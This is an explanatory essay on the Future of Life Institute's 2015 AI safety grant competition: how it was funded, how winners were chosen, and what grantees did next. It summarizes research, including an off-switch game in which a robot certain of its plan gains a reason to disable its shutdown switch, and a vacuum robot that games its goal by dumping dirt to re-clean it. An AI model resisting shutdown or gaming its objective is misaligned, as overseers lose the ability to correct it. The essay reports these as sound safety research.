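# The Future of Life Institute's 2015 AI safety grants as a model for seeding academic research

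## What was the 2015 grant round, and why was it held?

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run nonprofit in Boston, held an open competition for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Nearly 300 teams applied, and on July 1 FLI named 37 winners who would share about $7 million, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Most of the money came from the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the rest from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Applicants had requested a total of $105 million, according to FLI's annual report *Making a Difference*, so the institute could grant about one-fifteenth of the amount requested.

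The institute ran the competition as a request for proposals (RFP), a public call in which a funder states what it wants to support and invites anyone eligible to apply. Most of the awards were project grants. Each paid a small team for up to three years under a principal investigator, the researcher who leads the project and is responsible for it. One larger award, a center grant, was for setting up a research center on AI policy and forecasting.

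The grants funded AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend and avoid serious harm, rather than to make them more capable. Few university computer scientists did work under that name, and the funders wanted more of them to. This kind of spending, called field-building, aims to increase the number, skill and standing of the people who work on a subject, in addition to producing results from individual projects.

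### AI safety research before 2015

In 2014 two institutes did almost all the AI safety work: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. A few others, including FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, had only just started. The two institutes spent a total of $1.75 million that year, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, which is enough for perhaps twenty salaries. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field employed about 1,100 people full-time by 2025.

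These institutes were far removed from ordinary computer science. MIRI's research relied more on formal logic and philosophy than most machine learning did. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, his 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky saw fairly little overlap between the institutes' staff and people with real experience in mainstream AI. He also thought the AI field gave researchers little incentive to work on the risks.

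Two interviews from early 2014 help explain why. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that helped to create Open Philanthropy, conducted both. In *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave several reasons. Some colleagues associated the topic with science fiction and with a fringe that mostly lacked technical credentials. Others took any talk of risk as a technophobe's attack on their field. Most had nearer problems to work on, and working on distant ones would take time away from those. But he put the most stress on the lack of a technical framework for studying the questions rigorously. Until somebody built one, he thought money from the National Science Foundation or from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was "conceivable but unlikely".

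Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, who was president of the main AI society (AAAI) by the time of the round, put more emphasis on funding. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he said that AI researchers already accepted safety as a legitimate research topic, and cited work on whether a machine could be programmed to obey something like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. But he said funding agencies cared less about such work than about basic capabilities. He said research grants would probably attract academics, though the proposals might be hard to judge.

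Both men later won grants in the round, but they gave these answers about a year before the money existed, so I see no reason to discount them much. Their remedies differed. Russell wanted about a dozen researchers to go on retreat for a week or two, spend a few years publishing a framework and some first results, and only then approach government funders. The 2015 round was closer to Dietterich's suggestion, because it offered the money first and left the applicants to work out the framework.

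AAAI had already convened a panel of eminent people on long-term AI futures in 2008–09, without much effect. Russell remembered it mainly concluding that the technology was too far off to matter yet, and Dietterich, who sat on it, said it produced few concrete results.

### Conference, letter and pledge

FLI's first step was a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from January 2 to 5, 2015, with 79 participants. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists many mainstream AI figures on the organizing committee, including Russell, the three founders of DeepMind, Google's director of research Peter Norvig, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel. The organizers kept journalists out and barred anyone from repeating a participant's remarks without permission. These rules suited the topic because, by Russell's account, a professor could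 lose respect for discussing it.

The program opened with economics, then turned to when and how people might build human-level AI. Later writers usually call human-level AI artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all intellectual tasks. The "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI able to improve itself might do so very fast, came only on the second evening, in a session where Musk spoke. The last morning covered law and ethics.

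Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and co-founder of both FLI and CSER, paid for the meeting, and CSER helped to organize it. The meeting was cheap. Conferences, mostly this one, made up about 5% of the institute's $2.9 million of spending that year, or less than $150,000. The meeting also seems to have been a good place to recruit applicants, since at least 14 of the 37 people who led winning projects appear in its group photograph or in its participant list, *The Future of AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2015). The other 23 or so presumably heard about the call some other way.

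The open letter came out within a week of the meeting. More than 70 people had signed by January 11, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the number passed 8,000 within the year. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, all leading neural network researchers. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild and does not mention extinction or superintelligence. It praises AI's potential to reduce disease and poverty, recommends more research on making systems robust and beneficial, and states the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

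The signatures showed that a respectable computer scientist could put his or her name to the subject, which went some way toward removing Russell's first two obstacles. They did not show that thousands of researchers feared losing control of advanced AI, and Open Philanthropy's staff were unsure whether the signatories did. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an August 2015 survey of the cause, the staff reasoned that if the signatories were worried about loss of control, that was a reason to take it seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, the people best placed to examine the risk were neglecting it, which was also a reason for concern. Because the argument reaches the same conclusion either way, the letter itself gives it little support. The signatures were still useful for recruiting academics, whichever reading is right.

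Musk pledged $10 million on January 15. FLI says the letter moved him, which fits his own statement: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". I doubt the letter was the only reason, because Musk was already an adviser to CSER, had spoken in Puerto Rico, and was among the first signatories. *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants*, a forum post that circulated the call, credits the gift partly to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. More likely, the letter gave an already worried donor a public occasion to give and some assurance that serious researchers would take the money. According to CSER (2015), most of the gift was to go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and policy.

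### A list of questions for applicants

The conference had produced a document to give professors who agreed with the letter something to propose, and FLI published it alongside the call. Russell wrote it with Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute and Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who was FLI's president. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) has the same title as the letter and carries the date of a later reposting. It covers economics, law and ethics, but its core is four technical headings.

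- Verification is proving that a system has certain formally stated properties ("Did I build the system right?"). The authors' example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers checked mathematically against a specification to guard against crashes and unsafe operations. An AI system is harder to verify because it acts in surroundings that its designers know only in part, and because it may go on learning.
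- Validity is making sure that a system which meets its specification does not still behave badly ("Did I build the right system?"). Tell a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, let it empty its own container, and it will dump the same dirt and clean it up again, over and over. The designer should have asked for a clean floor.
- Security is keeping unauthorized people from manipulating the system. Here the example is Heartbleed, a bug in widely used encryption software that let attackers read data from other people's servers. Better-built low-level software could rule out many flaws of that type.
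- Control is keeping meaningful human command over a system once it is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"). A self-driving car that must hand the wheel back to its driver is the plain case.

The paper explains how the first two are connected. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behavior satisfies requirements ψ". A system with a flawless proof can therefore still do harm, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. The vacuum cleaner has a wrong ψ, and no proof can catch this because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

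The second half of the document applies the same four headings to much more capable systems. Under verification, it considers systems that rewrite themselves, for which a theorem of Kurt Gödel's blocks the obvious method of proof. Under validity, it considers how a machine might learn human values, perhaps by inferring them from what people do. The security section suggests "containers" for systems that nobody yet trusts, and the control section discusses designs that would not resist being switched off. Without claiming that such systems are near, the document argues that a non-negligible chance of them is enough to justify a modest investment, as the chance of a fire justifies home insurance. It gives the example of Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction.

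This layout let a specialist in program verification find her own subject in the first few pages and apply without holding any view on superintelligence. It also created a risk that researchers would present work they would have done anyway as if it served the funder's purpose. Open Philanthropy's staff described the agenda in FLI's call, which drew on the document, as "very broad, and open to multiple possible interpretations". The field was small enough that Russell, who had co-written the document, later won the largest of the project grants.

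### The money, and why Open Philanthropy added to it

FLI set aside about $6 million of Musk's $10 million for this round, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. FLI kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's money for whichever areas later looked most promising, and a second round followed in 2018. Payments went through a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose host pays out on someone else's advice. The rules let universities take at most 15% of a grant for overhead, or general running costs.

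Open Philanthropy had named AI risk a priority in March 2015 and had followed the competition since it was announced. Its program officer Howie Lempel read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Baidu and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. In May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million, and it settled the exact sum after its representatives sat in on the review panel's late-June meeting.

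Open Philanthropy's grant write-up is unusually frank, given that FLI's staff reviewed it before publication. According to the write-up, the foundation's own readers found significantly fewer very strong proposals than FLI's early estimate had implied, but they still judged that there were more good proposals than Musk's share of the funding could cover.

FLI also had to spend Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, but applicants could ask for one, two or three years of support. If a quarter of the first year's money had gone to one-year projects, $500,000 would have had no project to go to in each of the next two years. Open Philanthropy could pay for the short projects because its money carried no such restriction. Its staff also looked for applicants who could spread their budgets over a longer period, and many agreed to.

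The foundation cared about the round as a whole at least as much as it cared about the extra projects. It saw the round as the first set of grants "explicitly seeking to fund mainstream academic work on the subject", and it wanted strong proposals to win and applicants to feel that applying had been worth their time. A talented researcher the panel rejected for lack of money might never return to the topic. The claim to be first is true if "explicitly" is read strictly. The US military already funded some related research, including verified software and machines that consult a human operator on hard decisions, but nobody had invited professors to apply for money for AI safety as such.

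The usual measure of what the extra money changed is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that the added projects would otherwise have won money from this competition, since Musk's share had a fixed ceiling. It also guessed that some of the round's projects were fairly likely to have found money elsewhere, but doubted that most would have. I suspect the answer varies a lot by project, because a proposal on verifying software had established funders to turn to, while one on the values of superintelligent machines had almost none.

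The foundation's own survey of the cause raised a more basic objection. If the largest risks were decades away, the people who eventually faced them might do all the work that mattered, and early efforts would be wasted. The staff replied that some risks might arrive sooner, and that a mature research effort takes years to grow, so it has to start before anyone needs it. They were unsure which of the funded directions would turn out to be useful, so they considered the variety among the proposals a strength.

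Karnofsky wrote that the foundation joined because a panel of experts would select the winners, and that it would not have joined if its own nontechnical staff had needed to choose them.

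## How did the institute choose the winners and pay them?

FLI released its call for proposals on January 22, 2015, a week after Musk's pledge, and named the winners 160 days later. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) describes a two-stage application. Applicants first sent a summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a CV. FLI then invited the most promising to write a full proposal of up to 15 pages, with a detailed budget, a list of their other funding and the names of three possible referees. Teams that wanted to found a research center could write more at both stages.

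The Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) gives most of the dates. The number of invitations comes from Tegmark's *AI grant results* (2015), which reports that FLI invited "roughly the strongest quarter" of about 300 applicants.

| Date in 2015 | Step | Proposals in the running |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 | FLI releases the call | |
| March 1 | Short summaries due | about 300 |
| Late March | FLI invites full proposals | about 75 |
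| May 17 | Full proposals due | about 75, less some withdrawals |
| Late June | The review panel meets | |
| July 1 | FLI names the winners | 37 |
| September 1 | The grant period starts | 37 |

About one in four applicants were invited to submit a full proposal, and about half of those won a grant, for an overall success rate of about 12%. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) made 12,016 awards from 49,635 proposals in fiscal year 2015, a rate of 24%. FLI's rate was half that, but three-quarters of its applicants were turned down after writing little more than a page. Fewer than 40 teams wrote a full proposal and got nothing, compared with more than 260 if there had been a single stage.

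FLI funded an even smaller share of the money requested than of the proposals submitted, because the average request was about $350,000 and the average award was about $190,000. Part of the gap between requests and awards came from how FLI scored proposals.

### "Topical" and "impactful"

FLI asked its reviewers to check that each project was "topical", meaning that it aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial. Work on making AI more capable was ineligible. FLI gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then. A project could qualify by studying advanced AI directly, or by solving a present-day problem as a likely first step toward a long-term solution. The second option was much easier for mainstream computer scientists, but FLI told applicants that it would not fund existing programs recast to fit the call.

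FLI used "impactful" to mean the expected good per dollar. It listed eight factors to consider, including originality, feasibility, the team's qualifications and cost. Another was the chance of success multiplied by the importance of success, so that a risky project could win. On that factor, a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem scores the same as being certain to solve a problem one-tenth as important.

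Dividing by cost meant that a $500,000 project had to promise five times as much impact as a $100,000 project to rank equal with it. Reviewers probably found it easier to compare proposals on cost than on impact, because the budgets were known and nobody can measure the impact of research that hasn't happened yet. FLI set no upper limit on requests, but its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) told applicants that too high a budget could hurt a proposal, "effectively pricing it out of the market", and that referees could suggest cuts.

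FLI also tried to choose projects that other funders would pass over, so that its grants would support work that might not otherwise happen. It told applicants that a good candidate for its money would generally be a poor candidate for the NSF or DARPA, and vice versa. But this gave applicants a strong incentive to understate their chances of getting funding elsewhere.

FLI expected to spend roughly half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, and the rest on education, law, ethics and economics. The final shares would depend on the applications.

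### Rules that helped newcomers

Several rules made it easier for people who had never worked on AI safety to apply. At the first stage, applicants listed up to five representative publications on any subject. Institute staff explained in the call that publications on the proposed topic were optional because they wanted researchers to enter areas new to them. A grant's value to the applicant's career was one of the eight factors. Grants could also pay to release a professor from teaching or support a project during a sabbatical, which gives an established academic time to try a new subject without leaving the old one.

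Anyone from any country could be a principal investigator, with or without academic credentials. Independent researchers needed a host institution only at the second stage, and FLI offered to suggest one. At that stage, university employees needed their department head's signature and a host in the department whose post would outlast the grant. The need for a department host presumably mattered most to postdocs, whose contracts are short.

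Kaj Sotala, one of the applicants, wrote in the comments under *Request for proposals for Musk/FLI grants*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that he was unsure of his ability to do rigorous technical work. He had already written a paper on how an AI might learn concepts as people do. He applied because the first stage did not commit him to anything. He reached the second round and won $20,000, the smallest of the 37 awards. An applicant with his doubts might well have given up if FLI had asked for 15 pages at the start.

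### The review panel

Sixteen people reviewed the applications, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report*. The outside reviewers in the first round were mostly professors of AI, law and economics, with some experts from industry. FLI kept their names confidential. In the second round, FLI sent the full proposals to outside experts and then convened a panel to rank the proposals and adjust their budgets. Peer review cost FLI at most about $60,000 that year.

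Dario Amodei, who was advising Open Philanthropy, joined the panel. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that he argued for 11 proposals to go forward to the second round, and 10 did. Of those 10, four won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two either lost or withdrew.

The foundation had the impression that none of the 10 proposals would have advanced without Amodei, and it took the four that won grants as a sign that his presence had helped. Four out of 10 is slightly below the success rate for all invited proposals, which was about half, but it is still respectable for proposals that the other reviewers had apparently been ready to drop. The sample is too small to show much, though, and the grants were not an independent check on Amodei's judgment, because he also took part in the panel's meetings, where he could argue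 for the proposals again.

Open Philanthropy's staff wrote in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that they were very pleased with the panel's decisions. They thought the recommendations were consistently based on quality, without undue preference for either mainstream academics or people already in the safety field. The staff had seen every proposal and the panel's written reports, so they were far better placed to judge than any outsider.

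Besides Amodei's seat on the panel, the foundation disclosed many personal ties to applicants. Five applicants had links to the Future of Humanity Institute, where Nick Beckstead, one of the analysts involved in the decision, had worked. Dewey, who helped FLI run the competition, was on the institute's staff, and its director, Bostrom, won the only center grant. Some applicants worried about the panel's composition during the round. Such ties were hard to avoid in so small a field and are not evidence of favoritism, but they are a reason to want a second opinion, and nobody outside the process could give one.

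Lempel later judged that the foundation's involvement was worth the money it contributed, but he was less confident that it was worth the large amount of time he spent on it.

### How the money reached the researchers

The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a California charity, hosted the donor-advised fund and paid each researcher's institution after two months of checks. Researchers sent progress reports to FLI, while their universities' grant offices dealt mostly with the fund. The arrangement suited FLI because it had almost no staff and the winners were in six countries. Foreign institutions had to prove they were equivalent to a US nonprofit before they could receive any money.

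The 15% cap on overhead left more of each grant for research. A university could keep at most $37,500 of a $250,000 grant, leaving $212,500 for the project. If the same university added 50% to the direct costs of a federal grant, it would need about $319,000 from the government to give the researcher the same amount. FLI used this argument to persuade applicants to ask for less.

Winners of multi-year grants had to submit annual progress reports, which a committee would use to decide whether to end, cut, continue or increase each grant. FLI told applicants that the report was "not pro-forma" and that it expected to stop funding some projects. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists payments of about $2.6 million for AI research grants in 2015 and about $2.2 million for AI research projects in 2016. Together these come to about two-thirds of the $7.1 million awarded,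 the share expected two years into an even three-year schedule.

FLI had to spend Musk's money evenly from year to year, which made short projects awkward to fund. A small example shows how much Open Philanthropy's help could be worth. If a fund has $200,000 to spend in each of three years, one project that needs $100,000 a year for three years and another that needs $100,000 for a single year would use up the first year's money. That would leave $100,000 idle in each of the next two years, because another three-year project would also need money in the first year.

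If the researchers on the short project agree to spread its $100,000 over three years, it takes only about $33,000 a year, and the fund can afford a third project costing $200,000. Or a second donor, such as Open Philanthropy, can pay for the short project, and the fund can support a second three-year, $300,000 project. In that case, $100,000 of unrestricted money makes $300,000 of extra research possible. The real round was more complicated, but there too, unrestricted money could free up restricted money that would otherwise have gone unused.

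Lempel helped design the final budgets, and the foundation thought that about ten projects would have lost some value without his work. About eight of the 37 winners had been below the cutoff when the foundation decided to contribute. It could not be sure that all eight depended on its money, because FLI might have funded some anyway by shrinking other grants.

### Complaints and remedies

Open Philanthropy also noted several faults, which it considered minor compared with what FLI had achieved on a short timetable. Some applicants could not tell which kinds of research were eligible, a problem Open Philanthropy thought was partly unavoidable in such a new field. Others did not know whether or when to negotiate the overhead cap with their universities. Lempel raised these concerns with FLI during the round and believed that FLI made most of the changes he requested to its messages to applicants.

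The most damaging message was probably one about budgets. After the first round, FLI told the finalists by email that it expected a much higher success rate for $250,000 projects than for $500,000 ones, and a higher rate again at $100,000. The email ended by asking them to "do whatever you can to lower your project's budget". The advice came from the first-round reviewers and had the sensible aim of funding more teams. But it meant that people who had already decided to apply now had to write up to 15 pages for about an even chance at a much smaller grant.

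The awards were small. FLI had advertised project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, but the median was about $130,000, ten were below $100,000, and only one was above $300,000. Seven were for exactly $200,000, which suggests that the panel or the applicants settled on round figures below the original requests. Open Philanthropy was surprised to find in 2017 that many of the three-year projects averaged about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. Small grants could be much more useful to people with few expenses than to university laboratories with students to pay. Katja Grace's forecasting project, AI Impacts, received $49,310 for one year. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reported that this was enough, with $8,700 from another source, for a part-time researcher until September 2016.

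Several applicants told the foundation that they were thinking of withdrawing because of the budget pressure. They stayed, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. The foundation suspected that small budgets were part of the reason, and that the withdrawals helped explain why the winners included rather little work on deep learning, the neural network method behind most of the AI progress of the time. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions deep networks. The explanation is plausible but weak, because the foundation never got to ask the people who withdrew why. FLI's list of suggested topics, which emphasized verification and formal properties, could have had the same effect by attracting other kinds of researchers.

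The foundation's main remedy for any future competition in an academic field was to have people from that field check the application process and the messages to applicants before they went out. A machine learning professor could have told FLI how the head of a lab would read the email about budgets. The foundation also recommended more planning and a longer schedule.

The foundation blamed itself for a misunderstanding over the public announcement. It had expected more time to review FLI's press release but had not told FLI, and it resolved to settle such expectations earlier. A harder problem to solve was that FLI was both a partner and a fundraiser, so it had reason to tell the foundation about weak proposals but also to make the round look strong. The foundation felt that FLI had shared all the documents but had not pointed out certain issues clearly enough.

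Most winners had multi-year projects, but FLI issued the money as a series of one-year grants because of how its funding was structured. Once the projects were running, grantees reported that this made it harder to plan work, hire people and get their universities to approve those plans. For example, a professor can hardly promise a doctoral student three years of pay from a one-year grant. In 2017 the foundation concluded that it would be better to issue such grants for a project's full length, though it called this a minor lesson. The NSF pays for some multi-year projects in installments under a single award, and FLI could have done the same while keeping its yearly progress check.

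## Who received the grants, and what did they do next?

The 37 awards in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) published list add up to $6,704,830. FLI has also given totals of about $7 million, $7.1 million and, in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, $6.5 million. The $7.1 million may be the money available rather than the sum of the awards, since it is close to what Musk and Open Philanthropy contributed together. The figures below come from the itemized list.

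The 32 project grants totaled $4,756,023. Bostrom's center grant was $1.5 million, and four conference and education grants came to $448,807. In its call for proposals, FLI had said roughly how it expected the money to be split among fields.

| Field | Awards | Amount | Share | FLI's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 25 | $4,031,833 | 60% | 50% |
| Policy | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% | 20% |
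| Law, ethics and economics | 7 | $724,190 | 11% | 15% |
| Education and conferences | 4 | $448,807 | 7% | 15% |

FLI did not sort the list by field, so this count involves some judgment. The projects of Peter Asaro, Seth Baum, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Katja Grace, Heather Roff, Michael Webb and Michael Wooldridge count here as law, ethics and economics, and the other 25 project grants count as computer science. Baum, Cotton-Barratt and Grace worked on forecasting and priorities for advanced AI, which could equally count as policy. Moving these three projects there would raise policy to 26% and lower law, ethics and economics to 7%.

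Education got less than half its expected share, and only two of its four grants paid for teaching students. One funded a workshop for 45 promising AI students and the other a summer program for gifted high school students, and together they came to about 3% of the total. The remaining two grants paid for expert workshops and a one-day meeting in Washington on AI and jobs. Professors could also use project grants to pay graduate students, so the round trained people outside those two programs as well.

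About $2.5 million, or 38% of the money, went to people who already worked on AI safety or belonged to the small community around it. Bostrom's center accounts for most of that. Of the project money alone, they received about 17%, and most of the rest went to researchers established in other areas. Alex Aiken of Stanford proposed software with built-in proofs that it obeyed the laws of probability. Michael Wellman of Michigan simulated trading programs to find out how they might destabilize financial markets. Bart Selman of Cornell, with only $24,950, used computational complexity theory to study how fast AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

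### Four of the projects

Russell's $342,727 project started from the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. To avoid giving machines the wrong goal, Russell wanted them to learn goals by watching people. An existing method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for the goal that would make a person's observed actions the best ones available. Russell's group turned this into a two-player game in which a person and a robot try to achieve the same goal, but only the person knows at first what it is.

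The main paper FLI credits to the grant is *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues. Revathi Kumar (2016) summarizes its results in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*. The group proved that the best play in this game can differ from the "optimal" demonstrations the older method assumes. For example, someone making coffee alone takes the shortest route around the kitchen, but someone teaching a robot might do better to open the cupboard and show it the cups. The group also proved that, under reasonable assumptions, the robot can choose its actions from its current beliefs about what the person wants, without recording how it formed them.

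The same group then used a similar game to study off-switches. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth -10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Announcing the plan and letting her switch the robot off if the plan is bad is worth 6, because she prevents the losses. A robot with her interests as its goal therefore leaves the switch alone. A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting, and has a reason to disable the switch if she might press it by mistake. This result depends on the owner having good judgment. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to go ahead.

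Dietterich's $200,000 project was about "unknown unknowns", the things a system encounters that its designers did not anticipate. A program trained to recognize a thousand kinds of object will usually assign an object of a new kind to one of the thousand. More training data can make this worse. One standard method became more confident in these misclassifications as it was trained on more data, according to *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016), a profile that FLI later updated.

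The team gave every object an anomaly score and raised an alarm when the score passed a threshold. *Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection* (2016), a paper by Siddiqui and colleagues credited to the grant, helped explain why such detectors learn from surprisingly few examples, often 500 to 2,000. Setting the threshold was harder, because nobody can collect examples of every strange object. In 2018 the team presented a method that needs only labelled examples of familiar objects, an unlabelled sample from the real world, and an estimate of the share of unfamiliar objects in that sample. The estimate must not be too low.

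Suppose a sample of 10,000 objects seen on roads includes 1,000 unfamiliar ones. If 90% of familiar objects score below a certain threshold, about 8,100 of the 9,000 familiar ones should fall below it. If 8,110 objects actually do, about ten of them must be unfamiliar, so the alarm catches 99% of the unfamiliar objects. But the guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. The alarm would also go off for 900 familiar objects, and a car that stopped that often would be of little use.

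Owain Evans, an Oxford postdoc, received $227,212 to study a weakness in inverse reinforcement learning, which normally assumes that people choose well. Suppose someone divides the value of any reward by one plus the number of days she has to wait for it. Ten days ahead, a treat with a value of 6 is worth 0.55 to her, and a reward with a value of 10 that comes a day after the treat is worth 0.83, so she plans to resist the treat. Once the treat is in front of her, it is worth 6 and the later reward only 5, so she gives in. A program that assumes she chose well will infer that she values the treat more than the later reward.

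In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans and colleagues built false beliefs and this type of inconsistency into the program's model of the person. Kumar (2016) describes in *AI Researcher Owain Evans* how the program recovered the true preferences of simulated agents in small artificial worlds. The researchers also surveyed hundreds of people online, who explained the same behavior in similar ways and reached broadly similar conclusions about preferences.

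That result is encouraging, but the researchers had told the program which biases to look for. In *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018), Evans describes someone who promises to clean the house and then goes to a party. An observer can't tell from her behavior alone whether she was weak-willed or values living for the moment. Evans counted "realizing that this is very difficult, and understanding why it's difficult" as one of the project's results.

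Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, received $50,000. In the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, he proposed a system that would make the decisions a human overseer would have made if asked. Consulting a person about every decision is safe but slow. An email assistant might instead refer a few messages to its owner, learn from her answers, and predict her decisions about the rest. Christiano warned that the system might predict wrongly and cause harm, and that some decisions might be too complex for the person to judge.

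FLI's selected publications include no paper from Christiano's project. He later proposed amplification, an approach to the second difficulty in which people use AI systems to help them think a decision through. According to Davey, Evans had started a research project on amplification by 2018.

### Careers after the grants

The table covers 13 of the 37 recipients, including most of the famous ones, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of all 37 stayed in AI safety.

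| Recipient and award | Before | Afterwards | Link to the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, $50,000 | Doctoral student interested in AI risk | OpenAI, Alignment Research Center, then US AI Safety Institute | Same subject, but already committed |
| Owain Evans, $227,212 | Research assistant at MIT | Oxford until the early 2020s, now director of Truthful AI | Supported early papers |
| Katja Grace, $49,310 | Ran AI Impacts | Continued AI Impacts and its expert surveys | Paid for a year of an existing project |
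| Jacob Steinhardt, $88,050 | Doctoral student at Stanford | Berkeley professor, co-founder of Transluce | Weak, since the award was for a summer school |
| Stuart Russell, $342,727 | Berkeley professor, already worried about AI risk | Founded a safety center at Berkeley | Strong continuity of research |
| Thomas Dietterich, $200,000 | Machine learning professor | Still studying unfamiliar objects in 2025 | Strong continuity of research |
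| Percy Liang, $255,160 | Assistant professor at Stanford | Larger safety grant, then head of a Stanford center | Suggestive |
| Francesca Rossi, $275,000 | Professor at Padua | AI ethics leader at IBM | Similar subject |
| Manuela Veloso, $200,000 | Robotics professor at Carnegie Mellon | Head of AI research at JPMorgan Chase | Little sign of one |
| Long Ouyang, $99,750 | Researcher on language and programming | OpenAI | Similar aim, no documented link |
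| Ramana Kumar, $36,750 | Software verification at Cambridge | DeepMind | Plausible |
| Fuxin Li, $121,642 | Computer vision at Georgia Tech | Computer vision at Oregon State | Little sign of one |
| Michael Webb, $76,318 | Economics student at Stanford | Research on AI and jobs | Similar subject |

The grants probably made the least difference to researchers who were already committed to AI safety. On May 2, 2015, two months before FLI announced the awards, Christiano discussed AI risk with staff at Open Philanthropy, a funder, and told them he favored bringing more talented researchers into the field (Open Philanthropy, 2015). After finishing his doctorate in 2017, he went to OpenAI, where he eventually led the team working on the alignment of language models (Filan, 2021). He would very likely have stayed in the field without FLI's $50,000.

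Evans is a slightly better case for the round, because he was just starting out. He moved from MIT to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2015, the year of the award (Evans 2020). But his fellowship carried the name of the insurer Amlin, so he presumably had other support. His recent work, listed on his website, includes a study of how training a language model on a narrow task can make it misbehave broadly. This is still safety research, but on a different problem from the one FLI funded.

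Among the established academics, Liang is the best evidence that interest in AI safety grew after the round. He was an assistant professor when he won his grant, which was for systems that detect when their assumptions have failed (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Percy Liang*). Two of the papers credited to the round came from his group. One described a program that answers only when every model consistent with its data gives the same answer. The other, written with Steinhardt, described a way to estimate a model's error rate in new conditions without knowing the correct answers.

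In May 2017, Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $1,337,600 over four years, more than five times Liang's FLI grant, for him and three graduate students to work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* lists Daniel Dewey, who had helped run FLI's competition, as the grant's investigator. Open Philanthropy staff had also read the 2015 proposals. The FLI round may well have introduced Liang to his later funder, though he could have gotten the money without it.

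Safety is now only part of Percy Liang's work. He directs Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models and concentrates on making language models more open and testing them rigorously, according to the university's page on him. Schmidt Sciences also lists him under its AI Safety Science program.

Dietterich has stayed closest to his 2015 topic. In early 2015 he told Oregon State University that mistakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks were more realistic dangers than machines taking over. In a conference talk, *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) reviewed what researchers had learned since 2016 about systems that encounter unfamiliar things, and Dietterich (2025) was still describing methods for detecting unknown unknowns. FLI hoped for this kind of sustained work when it let professors start from present-day problems, although he might have pursued the subject without the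 grant.

Dietterich's students mostly went elsewhere. *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2021) lists six student collaborators, including one at Nvidia, one at a cybersecurity company and one at a cancer research center. The best-known exception is Dan Hendrycks, who was then at Berkeley and went on to lead the Center for AI Safety. The list doesn't show which of the students, if any, FLI funded.

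Rossi praised the program in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 announcement for filling "a gap in the overall scenario of international funding programs". By the following year she was at IBM Research, and she later led its work on AI ethics, a subject close to her project on building ethical principles into group decisions. Veloso used her grant to make robots explain in words what they had done, then moved into finance. The project was a natural extension of her earlier work, and her later job gives little reason to think the grant redirected her.

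Ouyang's case is the easiest to overinterpret. He wanted software to follow what people mean rather than what they literally say. In *AI Researcher Long Ouyang*, Kumar (2016) gives the example of a person who shows a computer the strings A, AAA and AAAAA. A literal program may infer the rule "contains the letter A", while people see that each string has an odd number of As.

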